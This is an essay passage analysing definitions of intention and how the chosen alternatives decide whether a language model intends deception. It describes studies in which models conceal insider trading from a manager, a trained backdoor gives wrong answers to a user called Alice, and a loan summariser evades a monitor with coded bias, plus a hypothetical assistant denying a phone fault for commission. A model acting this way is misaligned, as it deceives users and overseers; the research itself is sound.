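Someone can save Tom and Jim, save George, or do nothing. He values each life at 10 and loses 1 by making any rescue. Saving Tom and Jim would also ruin his new shoes, which he values at 10.5. Saving the two men is therefore worth 20 − 10.5 − 1 = 8.5 to him, and saving George is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so he saves George. If the reference set contains only doing nothing, he intended to save George but did not intend to protect his shoes. If it also contains saving Tom and Jim, he intended to protect his shoes as well, because guaranteeing that they survive would raise the value of saving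 the two men to 19, above the 9 for saving George. The smaller set misses an intention that most of us would want to know about.

A man chooses between two jobs that both pay $1,000, which is worth 5 to him. The first would also impress his girlfriend, worth 3, and the second would please his parents, worth 2. Working subtracts 1. The first job therefore gives him 7, the second 6, and no job 0, so he takes the first. Compared with having no job, he intended to earn the money and impress his girlfriend. Compared with the second job, he intended only to impress her, because he would have earned the money either way.

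Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept both answers about the jobs. If everyone expected the man to take the second job, we treat the money as given. The reference set of alternative actions then works like the contrast in a causal claim.

The other two examples are more troubling because we need to know what the agent intended before we can choose the reference set, so the set can't help us much when the intention is in dispute. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner anticipate the complaint that a free choice of set invites ad hoc choices, and reply that there are principled candidates, such as the default act and the act society regards as moral. But Daniel's second programme was a serious possibility by any criterion, because he was choosing between the two. The main reason to leave it out is that including it gives the wrong answer. With the shoes, we add an alternative for the same reason, to avoid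 a wrong answer.

Definition 4.4 identifies which variables an agent meant to affect, but not in which direction. A surgeon who removes part of a cancer patient's lung means to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the death that sometimes follows. Under Definition 4.8, which adds the direction, an agent intends the result with the highest expected utility among those it considers possible.

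### From acts to policies

Ward and colleagues found a fault in Definition 4.8. Their example is a recommender system that scores 1 whenever a user watches what it shows. Suppose some users fall asleep with the app running, which gives the system its best score. Definition 4.8 then treats the sleeping users as the intended result, though the system can't send anyone to sleep, and leaves out the ordinary viewing that explains why the system chose its content.

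Their own Definition 6 compares policies rather than single acts. It also ties intentions to particular *settings*, which are assignments of values to the exogenous variables. An agent that follows policy π intentionally causes an outcome in a setting if the reference set contains an alternative policy π̂ such that

expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π̂ with certain outcomes fixed in certain settings.

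"Fixed" outcomes are held at the values π would have produced. The outcome must be among those fixed in that setting, and no smaller selection of outcomes or settings may satisfy the inequality.

Suppose half the recommender's users prefer comedy and half prefer drama. They all watch addictive content, but otherwise watch only what matches their taste. The system always shows addictive content, so everyone watches and its expected utility is 1. Suppose the only alternative policy is to always show comedy, which has an expected utility of 0.5 because the drama fans don't watch. If the drama fans were guaranteed to watch, this policy would also have an expected utility of 1, so the system intentionally causes them to watch. It does not intentionally cause the comedy fans to watch, because they would also watch under the alternative. If the only alternative is instead to always show drama, the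 system intentionally causes the comedy fans to watch, but not the drama fans.

Ward and colleagues show that, under the definition, if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision was an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world (Theorem 7). It follows that if an outcome in some setting is the same under every policy, the agent doesn't intentionally cause it (Corollary 8). The system therefore doesn't intentionally cause the sleeping users to stay asleep, because they would stay asleep whatever it showed.

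Corollary 8 needs a qualification, as an invented case shows. An employee can leave the till alone, or take 10 from it and falsify the books, which takes effort worth 1. He would lose 20 if an audit found money missing. The audit finds nothing under either policy, because either no money is missing or the books hide the loss. Stealing therefore leaves him with 9. Suppose instead that he does nothing, but the money is guaranteed to move from the till to his pocket. The books are honest, so the audit reveals the loss and he ends up with −10. Doing nothing is as good as stealing only if the clean audit is guaranteed too, which leaves him with 10. Definition 6 therefore correctly counts the clean audit as intended, even though it occurs under both policies. The proof of the corollary covers changes of policy by themselves, but not changes made while other outcomes are held fixed. The corollary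 holds when the outcome would stay the same whatever else we fixed, as with the sleeping users.

### The best alternative or any alternative

Adding alternatives to the reference set also affects the two definitions differently. Definition 4.4 uses the *best* alternative in the set at both steps. Adding a good alternative makes it easier for a small group of outcomes to be enough, so a larger group may no longer qualify, and its members may stop being intended. Definition 6 requires only that *some* alternative policy satisfy the inequality. If we apply the whole definition to one alternative at a time, the agent intends an outcome whenever at least one alternative in the set gives that result, so adding alternatives can create intentions but never remove them.

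The wording of Definition 6 is somewhat ambiguous. Its last condition, that no smaller selection satisfies the inequality, could apply to every policy in the set, which would make the definition behave like the older one. But the appendix by Ward and colleagues supports applying the definition to one alternative at a time. It restates Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's notion as intention with respect to one alternative policy, and one of the proofs uses the same phrase for Definition 6.

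The philanthropist and the two jobs show the effect:

| Choice | Reference set | Intended, using the best alternative | Intended, using any one alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| First programme | Doing nothing | Schools and clinics | Schools and clinics |
| First programme | Second programme | Schools | Schools |
| First programme | Both of these | Schools | Schools and clinics |
| First job | No job | Money and girlfriend | Money and girlfriend |
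| First job | Second job | Girlfriend | Girlfriend |
| First job | Both of these | Girlfriend | Money and girlfriend |

If any one alternative is enough, we don't need to exclude the second programme from Daniel's reference set. The larger set gives the intuitive answer, and we don't have to know that answer in advance.

This reading has its own problem, because an absurd alternative can create an absurd intention. Suppose a commuter takes the train to be at work on time, which is worth 5 to her, while staying out of prison is worth 100. Taking the train is worth 105 in total, and staying at home is worth 100. Compared with staying at home, she intended only to be on time. Now add the option of setting fire to the station, which is worth 0 because it would make her late and put her in prison. That option matches the 105 only if we guarantee both her punctuality and her freedom, so under this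 reading she took the train partly to stay out of prison. If we compare the train only with the best alternative, staying at home, adding the arson option doesn't change her intention.

The list of alternatives therefore needs restricting under both readings, but for different reasons. If we use the best alternative, we can miss real intentions when the list includes good options the agent seriously considered. Using any alternative can lead us to attribute intentions the agent doesn't have, because the list may include options nobody would consider. The serious-possibilities rule is designed to exclude such options, so it seems to fit the second reading better.

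### The behavioural test

Ward and colleagues' behavioural test (Definition 13) doesn't require the agent's utilities. It treats the agent as a *policy oracle*, a function that takes a version of the environment and returns the policy the agent would follow in it. If the policy changes when the experimenter fixes some of the outcomes it would produce, but would not change if the experimenter fixed fewer of them, the agent behaviourally intended those outcomes. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) classes this approach with dispositionalist theories, which attribute beliefs and intentions to a system according to how it is disposed to act.

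The behavioural test in Definition 13 has no reference set, because the alternative is whatever policy the agent switches to. By Theorem 14, the test agrees with Definition 6 if the agent chooses the best policy under every intervention and keeps its original policy only if that policy is strictly better than the alternative. The proof also requires the reference set in Definition 6 to contain the policy the agent switches to, a condition the theorem doesn't state. If the set omits that policy, an agent may count as having an intention under the behavioural test but not under Definition 6.

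The test also needs a range of alternatives, which depends on what counts as a changed policy. This is easy to decide in a video game. Ward and colleagues apply the test to CoinRun, a game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. Other researchers had trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, it carried on to the end of the level, so by this test it had not intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places did not carry on to the end when the coin was directly in front of it, so it passed the test.

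Any edit to the prompt may change a language model's wording. If every change of wording counted as a new policy, the model would count as intending almost any outcome under the test. Ward and colleagues count a change only if the outputs are "semantically different", and they acknowledge that this can be hard to judge. In effect, whoever compares the two replies draws up a list of answers, grouped by meaning, after the model has replied.

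They demonstrated the test in 2024 on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model:

- **The ambulance.** A user thought he was having a heart attack and asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call the emergency number and not to treat himself. When the prompt added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By the test, it had intended to get the user to seek medical help.
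- **The banana.** The instructions set GPT-4 the goal of making the user say "banana". Asked about breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. If the user had already suggested a banana, it simply agreed. If the user suggested an apple, it went on hinting, so it had intended to make the user say "banana" but not "apple".
- **The translation.** A user asked for an English translation of French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, and GPT-4 provided it. When the user added that he already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him how to make explosives.

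Ward and colleagues offer two readings of the translation case. In the first, GPT-4 didn't connect the French text with C-4 until the user mentioned C-4. It would then resemble a man who plans to kill his uncle and accidentally runs him over without recognising him, and so doesn't intend that death. On this reading, the test gives the wrong result because the experimenters misjudged GPT-4's model of the situation. In the second, GPT-4 knew what the text was, and the mention of C-4 changed how it weighed being helpful against being harmless. In that case, it may have intended to give the user the instructions.

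On both readings, the added sentence fixed an outcome and also introduced the word "C-4" into the prompt. A control prompt could separate these two effects by naming the explosive without saying that the user already knew how to make it. If GPT-4 refused that prompt too, we could learn nothing from its refusal about whether it had intended to teach him.

### Later applications

*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) turned the test into multiple-choice questions, which makes the range of alternatives explicit again. Each question has a fixed list of options, and a different choice counts as a different response. For a user with a headache, the options include suggesting a painkiller, rest in a quiet room or alcohol. A second version of the question adds that the user has already taken a painkiller. A model is scored as intending to help if it picks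 a helpful option the first time and a different helpful option the second time. The test can therefore find this intention only if the list contains at least two helpful options. GPT-4 generated the lists, and Ward, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this was circular when GPT-4 was also the model being tested.

GPT-4, the larger Claude models and the largest Mistral and Llama models came close to a perfect score for intending to be helpful and harmless. Another set of questions tested whether models intended unethical means to an end. One asked how to get the user a better job when the only suitable one belonged to his superior, and the options included spreading rumours about her. A model counted as intending the unethical outcome if it chose the unethical option when the goal required it and the neutral option when it didn't. A model choosing at random between two options would do this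 25% of the time, and the Claude models and the Llama models without chat training scored near 25%. None of the models showed the unethical intention consistently. Ward, Yang and colleagues look at consistency over many questions because a model choosing at random can happen to change its answer without intending anything.

More recent work on AI agents varies in how explicitly it specifies the alternatives. Starace and colleagues use a definition of deception that refers to an alternative policy without saying which policies qualify. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis, measures evidence of intention by comparing an agent's policy with the best and worst policies in a set. This measure allows for degrees, but the result still depends on which policies are in the set. A policy that looks close to the best will look less deliberate if someone adds a better one.

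*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) uses a legal definition of intention from the philosopher Antony Duff that doesn't mention alternative actions. An agent acts with the intention of bringing about a result if it wants the result, believes the act might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. Alternatives enter when the paper applies this definition to agents trained by reinforcement learning, which makes acts that earn rewards more frequent. If one act leads to a rewarded result more often than another, training makes the first more likely and the second less likely. The explanation of how the agent came to act as it does therefore involves a comparison with the other acts it tried in training. The paper concedes that calling the effect of this training a belief may stretch the word.

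In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) ran an experiment close to the behavioural test. The prompt cast the model as Alpha, a trading system that had received a secret tip about a merger and traded on it. It was then asked whether it had received non-public information before the announcement. In one version, its manager Amy knew only what Alpha's report told her. In the other, she already knew about the tip, so a denial could not mislead her. Shkolnikov measured how strongly the model favoured the concealing answer over the truthful one before the sampler chose between them. When Amy didn't know about the tip, the preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher in Google's Gemma 4 and 13 points higher in Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 than when she did.

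Wording had a large effect that these averages don't show. The differences were 59 and 25 points with positively framed questions, but only 8 points and 1 point with negatively framed ones. Definition 13 would also guarantee the outcome of the lie by keeping Amy ignorant whatever Alpha answered, whereas Shkolnikov made that outcome impossible. In both cases Alpha's answer no longer affects what Amy knows, so the results are still good evidence that misleading her was part of the reason for the preference.

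It is harder to tell which further goal the concealment served. When the prompt told Alpha to maximise returns, both models favoured concealment more, even where concealing the tip would mean losing the gains. Shkolnikov treats this comparison as exploratory, but it suggests that a goal in the prompt can change a model's behaviour without becoming its reason for acting.

An experimenter who compares only one sampled reply from before an intervention with one from after it may mistake the sampler's randomness for an effect of the intervention. Measuring the model's preferences before sampling guards against this error. In a separate task, Shkolnikov asked the models factual questions about a log. When the sampler could still produce the false answer, about one reply in five was false, and false replies occurred even when the model preferred the true answer. But to measure preferences this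 way, the experimenter must first choose which answers to compare. Shkolnikov's measure compares a concealing answer with a truthful one, so it can't detect a preference for refusing to answer.

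## Are a language model's alternatives strings of tokens, answers or policies?

We can list a model's alternatives as answers, as Shkolnikov does with his pair, or as strings of tokens or policies. Each gives a different list of what else the shopping assistant could have done when it said "No".

### Strings of tokens

A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can begin a reply in 100,000 ways and continue each of these in 100,000 more. For a reply of 50 tokens, that makes

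100,000^50 = (10^5)^50 = 10^250 strings.

The strings a language model could produce include admissions of the battery fault in many wordings, as well as denials and unrelated text such as recipes, but nearly all of them are gibberish. Unless the operator cuts off unlikely tokens, "it could have said something else" is true of any model and any reply, so it is useless as a defence or an accusation.

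*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measures how widely a model's probabilities spread. Its *branching factor* is the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave as much uncertainty as the model's real probabilities do, averaged over the reply. For Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct, answering science and mathematics questions at temperature 0.6 with a top-p threshold of 0.9, it was 1.28. If that average held for a 50-token reply, the model would in effect have 1.28^50 strings to draw from, or roughly 230,000. Another model, writing stories at temperature 1, had a branching factor of 2.17, which gives about 7 × 10^16 strings for a reply of the same length. Both numbers are far smaller than 10^250, but even a range of 230,000 values is too large to work with, and most of the values would presumably differ only in wording.

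The branching factor also depends on training. The training that turns a text predictor into an assistant reduced it in some cases from about 12 to 1.2 at the start of a reply. An opening "Yes" might have been one of a dozen plausible first words before this training and rare afterwards. Its low probability alone doesn't remove it from the serious possibilities. If improbable replies didn't count, the models that lie most consistently would be excused, because their honest replies are the least probable.

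If each token is a separate act, it is also hard to say which act was the lie. Before the first token, the assistant could still have written "Yes, it has a fault". After "No, this phone", it could only finish the denial or take it back. Yang and colleagues cut off a reasoning model's exam answers after 25 tokens and after 200, and had the model write new endings. Accuracy fell substantially in both cases, which they took as a sign that the model had already committed to a course. If the phone reply works the same way, "No" settled almost everything, and the later tokens had few alternatives that mattered.

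### Each token or the whole reply as the action

Researchers who train language models by reinforcement learning have to specify what counts as the agent's action. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2026) distinguish two approaches in *SeeUPO*. In token-level learning, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. In sequence-level learning, the action is the complete reply. A single exchange is then a *contextual bandit*, a problem in which the agent sees a situation, makes one choice and receives a reward. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard training algorithm, works at the token level, while some newer ones treat the whole reply as the action.

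The two approaches can describe exactly the same task. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) starts from a reward for complete replies and rewrites it token by token. Each action is a token, which is added to the text without any element of chance. The model receives no reward until it produces the token that ends the reply, when it receives the whole reward. The expected reward is the same under both descriptions, so neither the model nor the reward determines whether a fifty-token reply is one act or fifty.

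In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued for treating the whole reply as one action, because in training from human feedback only complete replies receive a meaningful reward. They compared two simple algorithms that differ mainly in this respect, using GPT-4 to judge the trained models' replies against reference replies. On a summarising task, the whole-reply version beat the reference replies 70.7% of the time and the token version 70.4%. On a set of dialogues, the figures were 37.9% and 36.4% with one base model, and 55.3% and 52.3% with another. The margins are small, but treating each token as an action evidently brought no benefit here. PPO, which also treats each token as an action, did worse in all three tests, but it differs from both algorithms in other ways too.

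*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument. Training usually reuses replies from a slightly older version of the model, so the algorithm has to correct for how much more or less likely the current version is to produce them. Correcting token by token relies on a single sample at each step, and the resulting noise builds up over a long reply. The researchers had seen this ruin training runs beyond repair. They argue that "the unit of optimization objective should match the unit of reward", so they make one correction for the whole reply.

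A similar principle is plausible for deception. The customer forms her belief about the phone after reading the reply, so the outcome depends on the reply as a whole, and we should judge the whole reply as the act. This seems a better reason for choosing whole replies than faster training, since a description can help an algorithm learn even if it is unrelated to what an agent chooses.

But a whole reply can be too large a unit. *HISPO* (2026) objects that this approach treats a long chain of reasoning as one block and ignores its segments. If the assistant writes three paragraphs about the phone and only the second contains a falsehood, the list of alternatives should include the reply that changes only that paragraph. Zheng and colleagues themselves offer a variant for multi-turn conversations that adjusts the reward for individual tokens.

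In such conversations the turn is a natural boundary because it ends where someone else can respond. Hu and colleagues point out that the next state then depends on the environment, which here means the customer. *Stratagem* (2026), which trains models by having them play games against themselves, also treats the complete response in each turn as the action. It argues that meaningful units of reasoning span many tokens, and that a reward at the end of a game is hard to divide among thousands of tokens. On this view, a seller who answers a used-car buyer's five questions in turn performs five acts, each with its own alternatives.

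### Answers grouped by meaning

Counting a reply as one act still leaves 10^250 of them, since "No" and "Nope" remain different replies. Yuan, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *ActionOPD*, solve this by defining the act by its meaning:

probability of an answer = the sum of the probabilities of all replies that express it.

Suppose the assistant replies with just "No" 30% of the time, with other denials 20% of the time, and with each of eight wordings of the admission 5% of the time. As a single string, "No" is six times as likely as any wording of the admission. But when the replies are grouped by meaning, denial leads admission by only 50% to 40%.

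Yuan and colleagues use this definition to train small models to make the same decisions as larger ones without copying their wording. A program compares the names and arguments of tool calls, and a language model settles any remaining differences. For messages to the user, the language model compares intent and factual content, so "Basic-economy tickets cannot be changed" and "Changes are not permitted for basic-economy tickets" count as the same act. The definition is workable at least for training, since small models trained this way scored 3.3 to 6.9 percentage points higher on average over four sets of test tasks.

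Two of its details also apply to the shopping assistant. First, the grouping rightly depends on the situation. "No" is a denial if the customer asked about a fault and a refusal if she asked the assistant to check. Second, tool calls count as acts alongside messages, so looking up the record also belongs on the list of alternatives.

For the phone question, the obvious groups are a false denial, an admission, an evasion and a refusal to answer. Someone could sort replies into these groups by hand, but researchers who need to sort thousands use *entailment*. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the usual procedure:

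1. Sample several replies to the same prompt.
2. For a pair of replies, ask a judge, which is itself a language model or a smaller classifier, whether the first entails the second and whether the second entails the first.
3. Put the two replies in the same group only if both are true.

*Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) gives an example in which "Einstein" and "He is Albert Einstein" belong together as answers to the same question. "It has a battery fault" and "It has a fault" don't belong together, because the first entails the second but the second doesn't entail the first.

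McCabe and colleagues compared automatic groupings of short answers with a human annotator's, using questions that have several correct answers. When the annotator had found more than one meaning among the replies, the automatic methods agreed with the annotator on about 84% to 85% of pairs of replies. Sales talk is probably harder to group, since an evasive answer is often worded so that it is unclear what it entails.

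The groups also depend on choices within the procedure, such as how to combine matching pairs. The method in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) compares each new reply with the existing groups and starts another group if it matches none. *VISTA* (2026), which audits models that interpret images, instead links every matching pair and counts all replies connected by a chain of links as one group. This would be harmless if the judge made no errors, because entailment is transitive. But a fallible judge might match "There is no fault" with "I know of no fault", and "I know of no fault" with "I'm not aware of anything". The chain then puts a flat denial and a cautious hedge in the same group, though the judge might never have matched them directly.

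The instructions to the judge matter at least as much. *VISTA* tells its judge to ignore differences in wording and level of detail and to compare the core claims. By that standard, "No" and "No, though a few batteries have run hot" could well count as one answer, but the second might have stopped the customer from buying. In *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward*, two replies match only if the classifier's confidence exceeds a threshold, so a lower threshold merges more replies.

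*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* explains that some methods record how similar each pair of replies is instead of dividing the replies into separate groups. That suits researchers who want to measure a model's uncertainty. But an action variable needs mutually exclusive values, so someone has to divide the replies into groups before testing for intention.

The list may also be incomplete. Nobody knows in advance how many different answers a model can give, and McCabe and colleagues point out that a sample tends to miss some. In one simple pattern they consider, the second most common meaning is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. With more than four meanings, a sample of ten replies can be expected to miss at least one. The missing one could be the admission, so its absence from ten replies doesn't show that the model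 would never give it.

#### Is "I'm not sure" an evasion or a lie?

Since the assistant operates as though the phone is faulty, "I'm not sure" is false as a statement about what it knows. As a statement about the phone, it is empty. We can sort the replies by what they claim about the phone, by whether they are true, or by their effect on a customer who buys unless someone tells her of a fault:

| Reply | Claim about the phone | True? | Does she buy? |
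|---|---|---|---|
| "No, it has no known fault" | No fault | No | Yes |
| "I'm not sure" | None | No | Yes |
| "I won't discuss faults" | None | Yes | Yes |
| "Yes, it has a known fault" | Fault | Yes | No |

"I'm not sure" belongs with the refusal if we group replies by what they claim, with the denial if we group them by whether they are true, and with both if we group them by their effect on this customer.

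How we group replies can change the result of a behavioural test. Suppose the assistant switches from "No" to "I'm not sure" when we guarantee the sale. Ward and colleagues count a change of meaning as a change of policy, so if we treat the two replies as different answers, the assistant intended the sale by this test. If we group both as falsehoods, its policy has not changed, and the test result is that it did not intend the sale.

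For deception, it seems best to put replies in different groups if they would leave the listener with different beliefs, because deception requires a false belief. "No" leaves the customer believing that the phone is sound. "I'm not sure" leaves her without an answer, even if she buys anyway, so it should have its own group. The groups therefore depend on the audience. A customer who has learned that salesmen say "I'm not sure" when they mean "yes" would learn about the fault from that reply.

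### Rules that cover many cases

One answer, however carefully we classify it, can't show whether the assistant denied the fault for a purpose. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that we must consider what a system would do in other situations before calling its behaviour strategic deception. Their example is a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may want its owner to believe it needs the toilet, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, that suggests a learned habit. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda suspect the same of a model that researchers had trained to give wrong answers to any user called Alice. A bluffing poker player, by contrast, would play the hand differently if he believed something else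 about his opponent.

This favours comparing policies. An invented example shows what the comparison adds. Suppose 5% of a shop's phones have a known fault, and the assistant has to look up the record to find out which. It earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and each look-up costs 0.10. It could follow either of two policies:

- **Always say "no fault".** This is right 95% of the time and costs nothing, so it scores 0.95.
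- **Look up and report.** This is always right and always costs 0.10, so it scores 1 − 0.10 = 0.90.

The assistant always says "no fault", and customers with faulty phones end up with a false belief. To find out whether it intended that belief, we suppose that these customers will hold it whatever the assistant does, and recalculate the score for looking up and reporting. The score is still 0.90, because the assistant is rewarded for correct answers, not for what customers believe. This is less than the 0.95 for always saying "no fault", so the false belief is a side effect. The assistant's reason was to avoid the penalty for looking things up, since looking up and reporting scores 1.00 if we set that penalty to zero.

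Now make the look-up free, and let each false belief in a faulty case bring the assistant 2 units, perhaps as a commission for clearing bad stock:

- Always saying "no fault" scores 0.95 + 0.05 × 2 = 1.05.
- Looking up and reporting scores 1.00.
- Looking up and reporting, with the false belief guaranteed in the faulty cases, scores 1.00 + 0.05 × 2 = 1.10.

Because 1.10 is at least as good as 1.05, the assistant intended the false belief. Every customer hears the same words as before, so nobody could use transcripts of the sales to tell this assistant from the one that was merely trying to make fewer look-ups.

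The calculation guarantees the false belief only where the phone is faulty. Ward and colleagues call this a *contextual intervention*, and their definition also requires the smallest sufficient set of settings. Of 1,000 equally likely customers, 50 have a faulty phone. Guaranteeing the false belief for any 25 of them is enough, because looking up and reporting then scores 1.00 + 0.025 × 2 = 1.05. Each of the 50 therefore belongs to some smallest sufficient set, so the assistant intended to mislead all of them.

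If we considered only one faulty phone, we would misunderstand the assistant that always says "no fault" to avoid the penalty for looking phones up. Its denial earns 0 on that phone, while looking it up and reporting the fault would have earned 0.90, so the denial would seem to make no sense. Always saying "no fault" scores higher on average because 95% of phones are sound. The verdict on what the assistant told one customer therefore depends on phones she never asked about. If more than 10% of the stock were faulty, always saying "no fault" would average less than 0.90, and avoiding the penalty could no longer explain it. Whoever applies the test has to decide which customers and phones to average over.

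### Whose options are the other policies?

The example assumes that the assistant could have looked up the records and reported the faults. Ward and colleagues describe the reference set as the policies that an agent "could have followed instead", but do not specify which policies those are. They also concede that it is unclear how well the terms "agent" and "policy" fit language models.

Strictly speaking, a trained model has only one policy, because its weights and sampler settings determine how likely it is to give each reply to each prompt. If the shop adds the instruction "report every fault" and the assistant starts doing so, its policy hasn't changed, since that policy already covered prompts containing that instruction.

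We can still find other rules for the same model if we divide its input into the situation and the text that determines the rule. The situation is the customer's question and the database. The text that determines the rule could be the shop's instructions, or a plan that the model writes before it deals with customers, such as "say there are no faults, because looking things up is slow". The plan gives us a stronger reason to say that the model had another policy open to it, because the model wrote the plan itself and might have written and followed a different one, whereas the instructions came from the shop.

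Training could also have produced a different model, for example if look-ups had carried no penalty from the start. The developer had these options, because it chose the penalties and rewards. In a loose sense, the training process had them too. In one common method, which Hu and colleagues describe, the algorithm samples several replies to a prompt, compares each one's reward with the group's average, and adjusts the model accordingly. These alternative replies affect how the model turns out, but the finished model doesn't choose among the models it might have become.

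Smith and colleagues make a similar distinction. A stick insect deceives predators through a body that it didn't choose and can't switch off. They compare it to an image generator that learns to fool a second network, whose task is to tell generated pictures from normal ones. The generator succeeds because of how training adapted it, and it doesn't decide to trick anyone while it runs.

A harder case is a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. The rewards favoured applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor did not penalise. It may have planned to conceal its reason, or it may have acquired a reflex to write harshly about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues expect that it acquired a reflex, because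 the training task was so narrow, but say that only further investigation could settle the question.

In either case, training selected the biased policy over an unbiased one because it received more reward. That explains why the model exists in this form, but it isn't the model's own reason for writing a particular summary, just as the survival of well-camouflaged ancestors isn't a reason that a stick insect has. The developer chose the reward and may be to blame for the result without having intended it, since people often don't foresee what a reward will produce.

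### Choosing among the levels

Listing alternatives as strings of tokens requires no interpretation, because the strings are exact and anyone with access to the model can compute their probabilities. But if a definition of intention lets any one alternative establish an intention, a page of random characters is enough to imply that the assistant denied the fault partly in order to write readable English. Setting fire to the station caused the same problem in the commuter example. Comparing the reply only with the best alternative avoids this, but a researcher can't search 10^250 strings for the best one without some way of grouping them.

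Answers fit the accusation better than strings of tokens do. Someone who complains that the assistant lied to her means that it denied the fault instead of admitting it, and she doesn't care which synonyms it used. There are also few enough answers to list in print, so others can object to the list. However, the boundaries between answers may reflect a judge's instructions or an experimenter's preferences, and this is hardest to detect when someone groups the replies after collecting them.

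Comparing policies can distinguish carelessness from a plan to mislead, as the two assistants with identical transcripts showed. But this takes far more evidence. We have to observe the agent's behaviour on many prompts, assume how common each case is, and give some account of what the agent gains. We also risk blaming a model for a choice that only its developer could make.

These levels are compatible, because a policy can assign answers to situations instead of strings. If the record is always in the prompt and shows either a fault or no fault, four possible answers give 4^2 = 16 policies. With 10^250 strings in place of the four answers, there would be 10^500. For the shopping assistant, it therefore makes sense to group the replies into answers first and compare policies afterwards. The answers are then the possible values of the action variable, and the policies are evidence of why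 the assistant gave the answer it did. One of the 16 policies is to admit a fault when the record shows one and deny it otherwise. Before using that policy to conclude that the assistant intended to deceive, a researcher would still have to show that this model, and not just a better-trained one, could have followed it.

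## How does the verdict on one false reply change with the range?

To see how much the verdict depends on the list of alternative replies, we can keep one false reply fixed and change only the replies we compare it with. The shopping assistant again denies the phone's battery fault, but this customer buys the phone if and only if she believes the battery is sound, so we can treat her belief and her purchase as one outcome. The numbers in this example are invented. That outcome is worth 10 to the assistant, and answering her question is worth 4, whether or not the answer is true. Lying takes some effort.

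| Reply | Belief that the battery is sound | Answering the question | Cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lie | 10 | 4 | 1 | 13 |
| The truth | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| A random string | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A clumsier lie | 10 | 4 | 2 | 12 |

### The battery fault

To find what the assistant intended, we look for the smallest group of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would make an alternative score at least 13. When the list has only one alternative, it doesn't matter whether we use the best alternative or any one alternative.

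- **Compared with the truth.** Guaranteeing the false belief raises the truth from 4 to 14, which beats the lie. Guaranteeing that the question gets an answer changes nothing, because the truth already answers it. The assistant intended only the false belief.
- **Compared with the random string.** Guaranteeing the false belief brings the string to 10, and guaranteeing an answer brings it to 4. Only both together bring it to 14, so the assistant intended both.
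- **Compared with the clumsier lie.** This reply already misleads the customer and answers her question, so guaranteeing either outcome, or both, leaves it at 12. The assistant intended neither.

In the last comparison, the assistant no longer meets the first condition of deception, although it said the same words to the same customer for the same reward. Its reply saved only one unit of effort compared with the clumsier lie.

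The assistant can count as deceptive even if the truth isn't on the list. A refusal to discuss faults would score 0, like the random string, and lead to the same verdict. To clear its assistant, a shop would have to leave out every reply that doesn't mislead the customer. If the list contains both the truth and the clumsier lie, the false belief still counts as intended, because the truth would score above 13 if that belief were guaranteed.

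Some experiments include an honest alternative. *The Point of No Return* compares a deceptive continuation of a model's text with an honest one sampled from the same beginning. In the battery case, comparing the false reply with an honest one would isolate the false belief, while comparing it with gibberish would also show, unremarkably, that the assistant wanted to answer the question.

### Values and outcomes

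The calculations also depend on how we score combinations of outcomes that could hardly occur. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* raises this problem with the example of a man who bombs his own plane for the insurance. To apply the definition, we must say how much he would value a payout without an explosion. In the battery case, the truth scores 14 only if the customer still believes the battery is sound after the assistant admits the fault. The score of 14 for the random string is even stranger, because it assumes that gibberish answers her question.

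We simply added values to get both scores, which may not match what the assistant values. If it earned the 10 only when its own answer persuaded her, a belief she was guaranteed to hold anyway would be worth nothing to it. The truth would still score 4, and neither outcome would count as intended.

Costs can cause a similar failure. If telling the truth cost 3, perhaps because the assistant had to find her another phone, guaranteeing the false belief would bring the truth's score only to 11. Guaranteeing an answer as well would add nothing, so the lie would seem to have no intended outcome. We can avoid this by treating cost as an outcome too, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do when they define blame. If we guarantee the false belief and hold the cost at 1, the cost of the lie, the truth scores 13, so the false belief again counts as intended, along with the lower cost.

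The verdict also depends on whether we separate the belief from the purchase. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a student who studies for good grades and for the job that good grades will bring, each worth 10 to her. Guaranteeing the grades also secures the job, so the grades alone are enough of a reason to study, and by their definition she doesn't intend to get the job. Suppose the belief is worth 3 to the assistant because it ends the questions, and the purchase that follows is worth 7. Guaranteeing the belief still raises the value of telling the truth to 14, but guaranteeing only the purchase raises it to 11. By the same definition, the assistant intended the customer to believe that the battery was sound, but didn't intend the customer to buy the phone.

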